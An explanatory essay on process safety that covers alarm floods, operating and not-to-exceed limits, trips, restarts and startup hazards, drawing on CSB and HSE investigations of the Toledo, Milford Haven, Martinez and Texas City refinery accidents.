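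The operator also needs enough time. EEMUA recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as a safety layer. If the temperature rises by 0.5 °C per minute, the reactor takes 28 minutes to go from the alarm at 136 °C to the safe limit, which may be enough. At 1 °C per minute it takes 14 minutes, so the alarm should not count as a safety layer.

### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed Ben and Max Morrissey, brothers who worked there. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes a day in which one process upset led to another. That morning, a leak of naphtha, a light flammable liquid made from crude oil, forced one unit into an emergency shutdown. The crude distillation unit kept running but was unstable for much of the day.

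One operator normally ran the control-room console for these units. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the console recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of one every 12 seconds. From 7:00 a.m. until the fire, only two 10-minute periods had fewer than 10 alarms.

At 5:41 p.m., a drum that collects naphtha from the crude tower was overfilling. A control-room operator opened a valve to send the excess to a second tower, which was then handling only gas. That tower filled too, and an operator "shelved" (temporarily hid) its two high-level alarms. Naphtha then overflowed through a gas line into a drum that supplies fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

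The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. It was colour-coded as high priority, but the console had received 55 alarms by 6:17, counting from 6:10. The operator radioed the outside crew six or seven minutes after the alarm and told them to drain the drum as fast as they could. The crew opened drains to closed systems, but naphtha kept coming in. The Morrisseys then began releasing it onto the ground, apparently without the control room's knowledge. The vapour ignited at 6:46. At 7:04, an operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve.

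The delay in calling the crew probably mattered less than the failure to find out what was filling the drum. If the call had gone out at 6:10, the crew would still have been draining the drum as it filled. The evening's most frequent alarm was for high flow into that drum, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

The alarm flood may not fully explain that failure. The refinery had no written instructions for a high level in the fuel gas drum, so an operator facing few alarms might also have told the crew to drain it. But during another upset in 2019, naphtha had reached the drum by the same route, and operators had cut the flow before it got to the furnaces. The correct diagnosis was therefore possible, and instructions based on that incident would have made it easier.

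The hazard analysis had listed the operators' response to the second tower's level alarms as a safeguard. On the day of the overflow, an operator opened the valve that caused it, and the same small group in the control room then had to recognise the result, so their response was hardly an independent layer of protection.

An automatic safeguard could have closed the valve when the tower's level got too high. According to a note in the unit's design documents, this was "good design" but, on the basis of a generic layer of protection analysis (LOPA), only a relief valve was needed. The relief valves protected the tower from excess pressure but could not stop liquid from leaving through the gas line.

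#### Why the monthly figures looked acceptable

The console met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months of 2022 but missed them in July and August, when units were starting up. The flood target of 1 per cent of the time equals 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, so a plant can meet it even if one operator is overwhelmed for almost an entire shift.

For individual upsets, EEMUA's guidance describes 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes as "hard to cope with" and says that more than 100 will very likely make operators abandon the alarm system. At Toledo, the rate exceeded 50 for about four hours that day and reached 281 during the evening shift.

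CSB asked ISA to add targets for the length, size and peak rate of each flood. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that ISA intended to do so and had given a timetable. The refinery's new owner has already begun reviewing cases in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

### The Milford Haven explosion

Operators had faced a similar flood of alarms at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm upset the plant that morning, and an explosion followed several hours later. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, about the same rate as in the worst 10 minutes of the evening at Toledo.

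HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* found that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and the screens gave no proper overview of the process. Fewer alarms would have left the operators more time to notice that the valve reading was wrong, but would not have corrected it.

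Toledo's operators also had no display comparing the material flowing into and out of a unit. CSB had recommended such displays after BP's Texas City explosion, and one could have shown that liquid was accumulating in the second tower and where it came from. Staff at both refineries also kept units running when a shutdown would have been safer. HSE criticised this at Milford Haven, and CSB concluded that shutting down the Toledo crude unit, or circulating its contents without normal production, would probably have let operators cope with the flood.

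### Remedies and their risks

Plants can start by removing repeated alarms. At Toledo, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., and six of them produced nearly half of the total. Deadbands and delays would have prevented many of the repeats. CSB concluded that fuller use of such techniques would have made the alarm flood more manageable, and that operators could then have stopped the flow of naphtha.

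That conclusion seems optimistic if it rests on removing repeats alone. If each of the 203 alarms had sounded only once in those 75 minutes, the operators would still have received 27 every 10 minutes, nearly three times the flood threshold. A delay also leaves operators less time to respond, as the margin formula shows.

A plant can reduce the number of alarms further by rejecting more of them during rationalization. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms tenfold, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. Some rejected alarms carry useful information, so the plant needs to show it in another way, such as on a trend display. Otherwise operators may take longer to notice a developing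 problem.

Suppressing alarms according to the plant's operating state deals more directly with alarm floods. When a compressor trips, for example, the control system can hide the low-flow and low-pressure alarms that the trip will cause. It can also replace a group of related alarms with a single one. But the system may identify the plant's state incorrectly. The second tower at Toledo normally handled liquid but was passing only gas that day. Logic that classified it as out of service might have hidden its level alarms just as liquid began to fill it. The refinery's new policy allows suppression after an upset only if the alarms are irrelevant and hiding them cannot lead to a hazard.

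Shelving carries a similar risk because it relies on the judgement of an operator who is already overloaded. Some systems prevent operators from shelving safety alarms or limit how long they can shelve them. Toledo had such limits, but they did not prevent operators from shelving the tower's level alarms.

Priorities help operators choose which alarm to deal with first, but don't give them more time to respond. Even if only 5 per cent of Toledo's alarms had been high priority, the worst 10 minutes of the evening would have contained about 14 high-priority alarms, enough to count as a flood on their own.

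Automatic action does not rely on the operator noticing and diagnosing the problem. CSB favours a trip that closes the naphtha valve when the second tower's level is high. This trip would have stopped the overflow into the fuel gas drum, but it would have left the naphtha with one fewer place to go when the first drum was already overfilling. It would probably have needed a further step, such as cutting the feed to the crude unit. Like any trip, it could also cause needless shutdowns.

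After the fire, the refinery fitted an automatic drain to the fuel gas drum and limited how far the naphtha valve can open, which cut the maximum flow from about 30,000 barrels a day to about 10,000. The limit works without anyone having to make a decision during an upset, but it also leaves operators less capacity to relieve an overfull drum.

A plant could also set a limit on the alarm rate. If a console received more than, say, 50 alarms in 10 minutes and the rate did not soon fall, operators would have to shut the unit down or put it into a safe holding state. CSB recommended guidance on when an upset has become too difficult to manage, though it did not propose this rule. A fixed limit would spare operators from arguing for a costly shutdown when they have the least time. The limit would need testing, because a burst of harmless repeats could force an unnecessary shutdown.

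### How independent is the alarm layer?

Analysts using LOPA usually assess one accident scenario at a time and may give the operator's response the same one-in-ten failure probability in each. But the alarms in all of those scenarios may go to the same operator. When one upset triggers hundreds of alarms, that operator is likely to fail in several scenarios at once.

An average failure rate can hide this. Suppose an operator misses 2 per cent of critical alarms in calm conditions and 80 per cent in a flood. These are invented figures, but they show how much the timing matters:

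P(miss) = 0.02 × (share in calm conditions) + 0.80 × (share in floods)

If a tenth of critical alarms arrive during alarm floods, the operator misses about 10 per cent of them, which matches the tenfold risk reduction usually credited to operator response. If half arrive during floods, the operator misses 41 per cent, and the response reduces risk by a factor of only about 2.4. The second case may be more realistic for large upsets, because the disturbance that makes an alarm critical often sets off many other alarms too.

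A second alarm adds less protection than it seems to when the same operator must respond to both. If the two responses were independent and each failed one time in ten, both would fail only once in 100 times. But an operator who misses a high-level alarm because 50 others are sounding will probably miss the high-high alarm for the same reason. An analyst should therefore count alarms that rely on the same operator as one layer at most, and give that layer little or no credit in an upset likely to cause an alarm flood. A trip with its own sensor and valve acts just as quickly when the alarm rate is high.

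Some plants, like the one with the example fuel tank without a trip, still depend on people for the last step. Timed emergency exercises at such plants are most informative if they include the other alarms a real emergency would set off.

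## What happens when work continues past a limit?

At Toledo, operators had too many alarms to pick out the one that mattered. In November 2023, operators at Marathon's renewable fuels plant in Martinez, California, noticed the right alarms and followed their procedures for about 50 minutes, until a heater tube burst next to a colleague. The operators had a set temperature at which to start troubleshooting, and CSB's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) attributes the colleague's injury partly to the lack of a temperature limit at which to stop.

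### The heater and its limits

The unit makes diesel from fats and vegetable oils by reacting them with hydrogen, and it was starting up for the first time. A gas-fired heater warms part of the diesel and hydrogen on their way to the reactor. They flow through metal tubes, which keeps the tubes from overheating. Some tubes are near the flames in the lower "radiant" section, and others are in the "convection" section above, where hot gas rises past them. Marathon expected the new tubes to run at up to 780 °F. Their design temperature was 1,120 °F, above which they might not hold the pressure inside.

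Under Marathon's standards, operators troubleshoot at a normal operating limit, but at a not-to-exceed limit they stop troubleshooting and take a prescribed action. The Martinez site expected them to take that action within five minutes. The table compares the heater's limits with the values CSB calculated from Marathon's standards.

| Temperature measured | Normal operating limit, °F | Not-to-exceed limit, °F | CSB's calculation, °F |
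|---|---|---|---|
| Tube metal, convection section | 790 | None | Normal operating limit of 815 |
| Tube metal, radiant section | 1,100 | None | Normal operating limit of 880 |
| Fluid leaving the tubes | 730 | 1,100 | Not-to-exceed limit of 865 |

Marathon's standard called for the tube metal temperature alarm to be set at the lowest of three temperatures. For the radiant tubes, these were 1,108 °F, at which the metal would last another 100,000 hours; 1,120 °F, the design temperature, at which the metal reached its allowable stress; and 880 °F, which is 100 degrees above the highest temperature expected in normal service. The alarm should therefore have been set at 880 °F, but the site set it at 1,100 °F, only 20 degrees below the design temperature. It had not documented its reasons, and CSB could not determine how the site chose its limits.

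Marathon's corporate standards did not require a not-to-exceed limit for tube metal temperature, and the heater had none. Two API documents recommend two levels of alarm on this temperature, one for a possible long-term problem and one that calls for immediate action, such as a shutdown. The heater's only not-to-exceed temperature was for the fluid leaving the tubes. Marathon relied on it to detect a loss of flow, although API's guidance on heaters warns that this measurement does not do so effectively. The fluid never reached the limit that night.

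### From the first alarm to the rupture

| Time, 18–19 November | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 10:25 p.m. | Most of the diesel began to flow around the heater through an open valve | Nothing, because the instruments showed normal flow |
| About 10:45 p.m. | A burner lost its flame and the heater tripped | Waited for the heater to purge, then relit it at about 11:15 |
| About 11:30 p.m. | Convection tubes passed 790 °F and alarms sounded | Increased the diesel flow, drew in more air and lowered the feed temperature |
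| 11:45 p.m. | Radiant tubes passed 1,100 °F; some convection tubes already had | Continued troubleshooting |
| 12:20 a.m. | Nine of 13 temperature indicators were in alarm, and two tube readings were above 1,700 °F | Had a field operator shut off burners by hand |
| 12:21 a.m. | A convection tube burst | Began an emergency shutdown within a minute |

The heater's second fault was that two of its four lit burners had cover plates over their air intakes. Staff had fitted the plates the day before, when those burners were out of service. Unburnt fuel probably rose from these burners and ignited near the convection tubes. The operators did not know about the plates or the open valve. They sensibly sent more diesel to cool the tubes, but most of it also went around the heater.

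Operators could have cut the fuel to every burner from the control room. Shutting off only some of the burners was milder but more dangerous, because someone had to close valves beside the heater. The field operator had just closed his second valve when the tube burst. The fire caused third-degree burns over more than 80 per cent of his body, and surgeons later amputated parts of all ten fingers. The damage cost about $350 million, and the unit stayed shut for about a year.

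### Why the low-flow trip did not act

The heater had a safety instrumented system that would cut its fuel if the diesel flow fell too low. The system's meter kept showing enough flow because the diesel went into the wrong pipe after passing through the meter.

Meters cannot reliably measure a mixture of liquid and gas, so the plant measured the diesel and hydrogen separately before they combined. A pipe used only during startup joined the line between those meters and the heater. Hydrogen could enter through valve A or valve B. When the operators switched to normal flow, they closed A but did not know B was open. The route through B offered less resistance than the heater tubes, so most of the diesel flowed backwards up the startup pipe and on to the reactor.

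The startup pipe's own meter could not register reverse flow, so it read zero, as the operators expected. An interlock should have shut the heater down at a zero reading, but it was disabled, probably because nobody expected any flow in the pipe. Neither valve had a position indicator in the control room.

Marathon had missed two chances to find this route. Its 2022 HAZOP considered a startup valve left open, but the team assumed that extra hydrogen would flow towards the heater and saw no hazard. Four years earlier, an open bypass at the company's Detroit refinery had starved a heater of flow, and the low-flow meter had not detected it. Marathon told its refineries to look for similar bypasses. The Martinez site surveyed 41 heaters in 2019 and found bypasses around 14, but this heater was not among them. Its startup pipe was not meant to be a bypass, and the CSB thinks the reviewers probably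 did not see it as one.

A limit on tube metal temperature would have worked even if nobody had foreseen the cause, because overheated metal is dangerous whether the problem is lost flow, badly burning fuel or something else. The tubes already had sensors.

### Warning time and a rule for using it

The rupture came 36 minutes after the radiant tubes passed 1,100 °F. That is about seven times as long as the site allowed for responding to an emergency alarm, and about ten times as long as the workers at Givaudan had after the pressure reached its limit. The Martinez operators had plenty of time to shut down, but no rule required them to. Staff told CSB that they kept troubleshooting because no not-to-exceed alarm had sounded. When a plant has such alarms on some variables, staff can easily take the absence of one as a sign that work can continue.

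Troubleshooting can go on for a long time because each adjustment takes a while to show results and there is usually another to try. Shutting down has an obvious drawback, especially during a startup that has already been delayed. A stop limit sets in advance when to shut down, so operators don't have to diagnose the problem correctly first. The Martinez operators had little chance of doing that with the instruments they had.

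If the site had required a remote shutdown when any tube reached 1,100 °F, the burners would have been off by about 11:50 p.m., even with the operators taking the full five minutes. That might well have saved the tube, which later got almost 600 degrees hotter than its design temperature. If the tube had still burst, nobody would have needed to be standing next to it. CSB claims only that such a rule could have prevented the injury.

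The main difficulty with this rule is that one faulty sensor could force a needless shutdown. The site could instead require two tube readings past the limit, or give operators a few minutes to compare one reading with nearby ones. An automatic trip would remove the need for a decision, but it would need similar protection against false readings. At the rate the tubes heated up that night, a firm instruction to the operators would probably have been enough, but a faster hazard would need an automatic trip.

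The problem extends beyond Martinez. The CSB received reports of seven other heater tube ruptures between 2020 and 2024. At Valero's Texas City refinery in 2022, operators were inspecting tubes and shutting off burners at a heater about an hour before one of its tubes burst.

### The Board's recommendations and their status

CSB made eight recommendations. In the central one, it asks Marathon to add tube metal temperature alarms to its corporate standard, with set responses, including when to stop troubleshooting and move people away. The Martinez site would then apply the new standard to its heater, and API would add similar requirements to its industry guidance. Other recommendations cover flow that escapes after a meter, fuel that burns in the wrong part of the heater, and gaps between the site's practices and company standards.

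CSB also wants the site to check its valves before every startup, using an industry programme called Walk the Line. The chemical company Celanese introduced the programme in about 2010 and reported that incidents involving releases fell by 86 per cent within five years. This is encouraging, but a company's before-and-after figure can't show how much of the improvement came from the programme.

Marathon's first change to the limits would not have helped much. After the fire, it lowered the not-to-exceed limit for the fluid leaving the tubes from 1,100 to 850 °F. On the night of the fire, an alarm at 850 °F would have sounded less than two minutes before the rupture, too late for a response that could take five minutes. Marathon also made more extensive physical changes, removing Valve B, adding a position indicator to Valve A, and installing tubes with a higher design temperature.

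In July 2025, CSB closed its recommendation to the site on misplaced burning after Marathon installed a device that monitors oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane in the heater, adjusts conditions automatically and sounds alarms in the control room. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2025) records that the other six recommendations to Marathon and its site, including the two on tube metal alarms, stayed open with an acceptable response because the company had provided a plan and a timetable. CSB's *Status Change Summary API (Marathon R8)* lists the initial status of the recommendation to API as "awaiting response".

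None of the recommendations that the Board closed in May 2026 came from Martinez, according to *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (Coyle, 2026). The same is true of the closures in Coyle's January and March reviews.

New limits will also depend on people who know how to use them. *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* (Gross, 2026) reported in November that the state had fined the Martinez site. The state found that Marathon had not properly trained all the people who replaced its locked-out workers.

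### When an excursion does no harm

The tubes had already overheated once, eight days before the rupture. On 11 November, operators sent diesel to the heater for the first time, and Valve B was probably open then too. Convection alarms sounded within half an hour, and some tubes reached about 900 °F.

The operators asked for an infrared scan to check the readings. The supervisor who volunteered misunderstood and scanned the outside of the heater, where the temperatures were 300 to 400 degrees lower than the tube readings in the control room. The control-room operator took this to mean that the tube readings could be 300 degrees too high. A pump fire stopped the startup several hours later. Technical staff then concluded that the sensors might have failed, and nobody investigated further. Marathon resumed the startup on 15 November without formally checking the valves again.

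This has something in common with the normalisation of deviance, which Ogle and Walters warn about. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. Seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights that returned safely, and NASA had come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Something similar happened at BP's Texas City refinery, where operators had repeatedly overfilled the tower during earlier startups.

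At Martinez, by contrast, staff had seen only one such excursion, and they decided it was probably a false reading rather than acceptable. The CSB does not call this normalisation of deviance, and the operators on 18 November did act on the alarms. But in both kinds of case, the absence of harm makes it easier to leave the cause uncorrected.

A run of harmless excursions is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If each excursion has a probability p of causing an accident, and the excursions are independent, the chance that n of them pass without harm is:

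P(no accident) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the invented reactor's operators let the temperature pass 136 °C ten times without acting, and it comes back down each time. If one such excursion in 50 led to a runaway reaction, the chance of ten harmless ones in a row would still be 82 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, ten harmless excursions rule out only a risk above about 26 per cent per excursion, which is far higher than any plant would knowingly accept.

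Repeated excursions sometimes mean that a limit is too tight. A plant can then recalculate it and go through management of change, but a good safety record alone doesn't justify a new limit. In the meantime, staff should treat a high reading as real until they have checked it properly. At Martinez, that would have meant scanning the tubes themselves before the next startup.

### Do excursion counts predict accidents?

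Companies can also look for patterns by counting excursions. API's Recommended Practice 754 sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count releases of material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as excursions past safe operating limits and demands on trips or relief valves. Tier 4 covers how well the company runs its safety programmes, for example whether it completes training and maintenance on time.

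The case for treating Tier 3 events as a warning follows the logic of layer of protection analysis, in which an accident needs both an excursion and a failure of whatever protection remains:

accidents per year = excursions per year × P(remaining protection fails)

If the reactor has 20 excursions a year and the remaining protection fails in one of every 2,000, the plant would have an accident every 100 years on average. Halving the number of excursions would halve the accident rate only if the remaining protection stayed as reliable. Raising the limit would also reduce the number of excursions, but it would leave less protection beyond the limit.

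Stauffer defines a safe operating limit as the point at which troubleshooting ends, which Marathon called a not-to-exceed limit. Counting excursions past such limits would have missed both overheating episodes at Martinez, on 11 November and on the night of the rupture, because the tube metal had no such limit. The low-flow trip recorded no demand either. The loss of flame at 10:45 p.m. did trigger a safety system, but for a different fault. Counting excursions past the normal operating limit would have caught both episodes, but at a typical plant it would also include many minor disturbances.

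Testing whether a count predicts accidents is difficult because serious accidents are rare. CSB cites an industry estimate of about 3,000 fired heaters in US refineries. The eight tube ruptures reported from March 2020 to the end of 2024 therefore amount to roughly one for every 1,800 years of heater operation. At that rate, a refinery with 41 heaters, as Martinez had in 2019, would expect one about every 44 years. The real interval is probably longer because some of the eight happened at chemical plants, although the reports cover only ruptures that caused serious harm or damage, and counting the others would shorten it. No single refinery could learn from its own accidents whether its excursion count was a good predictor.

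Accident reports can't settle the question either. Investigators often find an earlier excursion, as they did at Martinez, but they start from plants that had accidents, so their reports don't show how often similar excursions occur at plants that don't go on to have one. A better test would follow many sites that define their limits in the same way and check whether those with more Tier 3 events later have more Tier 1 and 2 releases. These releases are more common than deaths, so the study could get an answer sooner than one that counted deaths. But the inconsistent definitions that Stauffer's survey found would make this comparison hard.

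Investigating individual excursions can be useful without that proof. The high readings on 11 November were a reason to find out why the tubes were hot, however many excursions the site had that year. A proper investigation would probably have found the open valve a week before the rupture. A company that counts excursions could therefore also track how many it has explained and how many of those explanations someone has checked.

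## What happens after a trip, and why is startup more dangerous?

The heater at Martinez lost a flame and tripped. The operators relit it half an hour later, and about an hour after that a tube burst. A trip stops one hazard, but operators then have to restart the plant, and the limits engineers choose for normal running often don't suit a startup.

### From trip to restart

After the invented reactor's trip has closed the feed valve and started emergency cooling, it normally latches, which means that the valve stays closed even after the temperature has fallen. Plants differ in the details, but the sequence usually goes like this:

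1. The operators confirm that the valve has closed and the temperature is falling. If not, they act by hand.
2. They look for the cause, such as a failed coolant pump, and maintenance staff repair it.
3. They check the conditions for restarting. Coolant must be flowing, the sensors must agree, and the vessel must not contain a dangerous amount of unreacted material. The control system may block a reset until some of these conditions hold.
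4. An authorised person resets the trip. This allows the feed valve to open again but should not open it.
5. The operators start the reactor, following the written startup procedure.

Suppose the trip instead reset itself at 141 °C. Emergency cooling would bring the temperature down, the feed valve would reopen, and the temperature would climb again because the coolant pump was still broken. The trip would have to work in every cycle. If it fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 cycles is 18 per cent. An automatic restart could also injure someone inspecting the equipment. In a furnace, it could let fuel into a hot chamber before fresh air had cleared the unburnt gas. HSE allows self-resetting trips where a plant can justify them, which might include a trip on a pump that fills a water tank, where an unexpected restart does little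 harm.

### What OSHA requires and what companies add

OSHA's rule (eCFR) requires written procedures for startup after an emergency shutdown. The pre-startup safety review is a separate requirement that applies only to new or significantly modified plant. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the review must confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and everyone involved has been trained. If the reactor trips because its coolant pump has failed, and the company fits an identical pump, the restart needs a written procedure but not a review.

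The rule makes qualified operators responsible for emergency shutdown, but its requirements for procedures and pre-startup reviews do not specify who may authorise a restart or mention latching or resets. Companies decide these points themselves. For example, a company might let an operator reset a trip after a known, minor fault but require an engineer's approval if nobody can explain the trip.

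Industry guidance goes further than the rule. AIChE's *Introduction to Operational Readiness* recommends a readiness check before startup from every kind of shutdown, because a plant's physical state often differs slightly from what the crew expects. AIChE's *Be Smart Safe Restart* (2020) advises companies to begin by recording the plant's state as they find it, including valve positions and where chemicals are stored. Checking the plant's state is more important after an emergency shutdown. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* (2020) raises the questions of whether the shutdown damaged any equipment and whether it left the plant in a different state from a normal shutdown. If the state is different, the usual startup procedure may not suit it.

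### Why normal limits fit startup badly

Many variables have to cross their normal limits during a startup. The invented reactor begins at about 20 °C, 80 degrees below its normal range. If it had a low-temperature alarm at 100 °C, the alarm would sound until the reactor reached that temperature, and the operators would learn nothing from it.

A trip can make startup impossible. Suppose a pump overheats without liquid flowing through it, so engineers add a trip that stops it when the flow is low. The flow is zero before the pump starts, so the trip would stop it immediately. Operators need a bypass that disables the trip while the flow builds up. *Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA of SU SD OM*, a paper from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, warns that some or all of the critical protection layers may be unavailable in abnormal operation. Designers may also have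 provided no layer for a hazard that arises only during startup.

AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) notes that many plants need manual operation during startup, when crews may be tired from long hours during the shutdown and under pressure to resume production. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) adds that operators may work on a modern plant for years without experiencing a startup or an emergency, because plants now run longer between maintenance shutdowns. Clarke, a risk engineer at the insurer Swiss Re, recommends testing operators every year on startup, hot restart and shutdown procedures, ideally with a simulator.

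### Limits, bypasses and reviews for startup

A plant can give each phase of a startup its own limits. For the invented reactor, they might be:

| Phase | Operating limits, °C | Fastest heating, °C per minute | Check before the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating the first charge | 20 to 100 | 0.5 | Coolant is available and the sensors agree |
| Starting the feed | 100 to 110 | 0.5 | Temperature responds to the feed as expected |
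| Normal running | 100 to 120 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The alarm at 136 °C, the trip at 143 °C and the safe limit at 150 °C apply throughout. The heating limit matches the rate of temperature rise used to set the margins between them.

Bypasses need limits too, including a timer, because without one they can easily outlast the startup. If the pump normally establishes its flow in 20 seconds and would take five minutes to overheat, engineers might let the bypass last one minute. It would end sooner if the flow became normal, and the trip would then be active again without anyone having to remember to turn it back on. The bypass should disable only that one trip, and a display in the control room should show that it is on.

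Clarke describes a 2004 accident at Formosa's plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, where a bypass was too easy to use. An interlock kept the valve at the bottom of each reactor shut if the pressure was above 10 psi. In an emergency, operators could override it with an air hose. A worker cleaning one reactor apparently went to the matching valve on a running reactor by mistake and overrode its interlock. Flammable gas escaped and exploded, killing five people. A supervisor was supposed to authorise each use of the bypass but did not have to watch. In 1992, the plant's previous owner had received a recommendation to supervise bypasses directly and use a sturdier system than the hose.

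The interlock at Formosa worked, but the operator could treat it as an obstacle. Operators face the same temptation whenever a trip interrupts a startup. CSB's *Safety Digest*, a summary of accidents during startups and shutdowns, says that staff must not bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting a startup or shutdown. A planned bypass is different because engineers have decided beforehand what it disables, for how long, and what protection remains.

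#### Reviewing the procedure itself

An ordinary HAZOP of a continuous plant concentrates on steady operation, so some companies also do one for the startup procedure. *Tame Your Transient Operations*, written by two ExxonMobil engineers for Chemical Processing, describes their company's method. The team divides a procedure into groups of related steps and asks whether a mistake in any group could cause a serious release. If so, it examines each step using 20 guide words, such as "who", "when" and "how long". Asking "when" about the step "open the feed valve" might reveal that nothing stops an operator from opening it before coolant is flowing. The article recommends including two operators, preferably from different shifts, who know how crews actually do the work.

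By late 2008, 27 of these studies had produced about 1,200 findings, or roughly 44 each. This suggests that earlier reviews had missed a lot, though the count does not show how many findings were serious or how many accidents the changes prevented.

A 2013 accident at Williams' plant in Geismar, Louisiana, shows what such a review might catch. The company had added valves so that it could clean one of two heat exchangers while the other ran. The valves could also cut an exchanger off from its relief valve. When workers prepared to switch exchangers, hot water heated propane trapped in the idle one. The exchanger burst three minutes later and killed two people. According to Clarke, the hazard review of the new valves apparently did not cover switching, and the plant had no procedure for it.

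### How much more dangerous is startup?

According to CSB's digest, incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. This figure comes from a 1995 CCPS book, which cites a list of large property losses that the insurance broker Marsh McLennan published in 1992.

*Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising* (Krembs and Connolly, 1990) describes an earlier edition of that list, which covered the 150 largest losses in the oil and chemical industries over 30 years. Of these, 36 (24 per cent) happened outside normal operation, a category that included shutdowns and maintenance as well as startups. The smallest loss on the list was $9.5 million in property damage, so an accident that killed someone but did little damage would not appear.

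Converting a share of accidents into a relative rate requires an estimate of how plants spend their time:

relative rate = (share of accidents outside normal operation ÷ share of time outside it) ÷ (share of accidents in normal operation ÷ share of time in it)

If 24 per cent of the accidents happen outside normal operation, and plants spend about 6 per cent of their time in that state, the accident rate is five times higher than during normal operation. If they spend only 2.5 per cent of their time in it, or about four weeks every three years, the rate is 12 times higher. The factor of five is therefore sensitive to the time estimate, and it is based on a small sample of unusually expensive losses.

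CSB also says that half of process safety incidents in refining occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, citing a 2010 study that is actually the *Chemical Processing* article on ExxonMobil's review method. The article's figure comes from work that a consultant, I. M. Duguid, published in 1998 on past incidents in the oil, chemical and petrochemical industries, so it does not describe refineries alone. Duguid's *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (2008) used a later version of the same database, which by then had 1,000 items.

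The ExxonMobil engineers add that a typical plant spends less than 10 per cent of its time in these operations, which would make the accident rate at least nine times higher. But their definition includes runaway reactions, emergency responses and releases of material. If the original count used a definition that broad, many accidents fell into the category only because something had already gone wrong.

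Other counts vary as much. In 1996 Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before merging with BP, analysed 15 years of its own operations and found that incidents were 10 times more likely during startup. In a 2016 analysis of major losses that Clarke summarises, 57 per cent resulted mainly from operational failures, and 63 per cent of those, or about 36 per cent of all the losses, happened during transitions such as startup and shutdown. AIChE found that only three of 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998 happened during startup of continuous equipment, though those three killed 22 people.

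Operators couldn't use any of these multipliers to calculate their own plant's risk. But startups take up so little of a plant's time that even AIChE's 8 per cent probably means a higher rate than in normal running.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, BP's refinery in Texas City exploded while workers were restarting part of a unit after a month of maintenance. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that 15 people died and 180 were injured.

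The accident centred on a 170-foot tower that separated lighter liquid hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Its level instrument covered a five-foot span near the bottom and could not register levels above about nine feet. The startup procedure called for a reading of 50 per cent, or 6.5 feet. One alarm was set at 7.6 feet and a separate backup alarm at 7.9 feet.

Staff had already reported that the level instrument needed repair and that the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read. Supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the instrument before startup. On 22 March, a supervisor stopped technicians from finishing their checks of the critical alarms, then initialled the procedure as if the checks were complete.

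BP's formal safety review should have caught this, but nobody carried it out. For two years, the refinery had required the review before startups that followed major maintenance, with approval from senior managers and confirmation that nonessential people had left the area. The coordinator for this part of the refinery did not know the requirement applied.

#### How the tower filled

The night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09, but the backup alarm never did. The crew stopped filling when the instrument read 99 per cent, but the liquid was already above the instrument's range. They left the day crew a brief log entry that did not say how full the equipment was.

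The day crew resumed the startup at 9:51. After a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full, the control-room operator thought he should not send the heavier liquid to storage, so he closed the valve at the bottom of the tower. Liquid flowed into the tower for the next three hours with none flowing out.

| Time | Instrument reading | Level that the reading implied, feet | Actual level, feet |
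|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 | 13.3 |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 | 158 |

The reading fell while the level rose because the instrument worked by buoyancy. Once liquid covered it completely, a further rise in level did not affect the reading. But the furnace was heating the liquid, which became less dense and pushed up on the instrument with less force. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed, so the false reading looked right, and the backup alarm did not sound, which seemed to confirm it.

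The operator could have spotted the problem from the flow meters. Three hours of feed at about 20,000 barrels a day is about 105,000 gallons, enough to fill about 115 feet of the tower. But the control system showed the flows in and out on different screens, and neither the procedure nor the operator's training explained how to compare them. The operator was also running two other units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The one supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody with similar experience replaced him.

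At 12:41 the pressure rose, and the crew reduced the heat and began opening the bottom valve. Liquid started to leave the tower at 12:59. This hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower expanded further and began to boil. At 1:14, liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran 148 feet down to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the valves to about 64 psi, and the valves, which were set at 40 to 42 psi, opened for six minutes.

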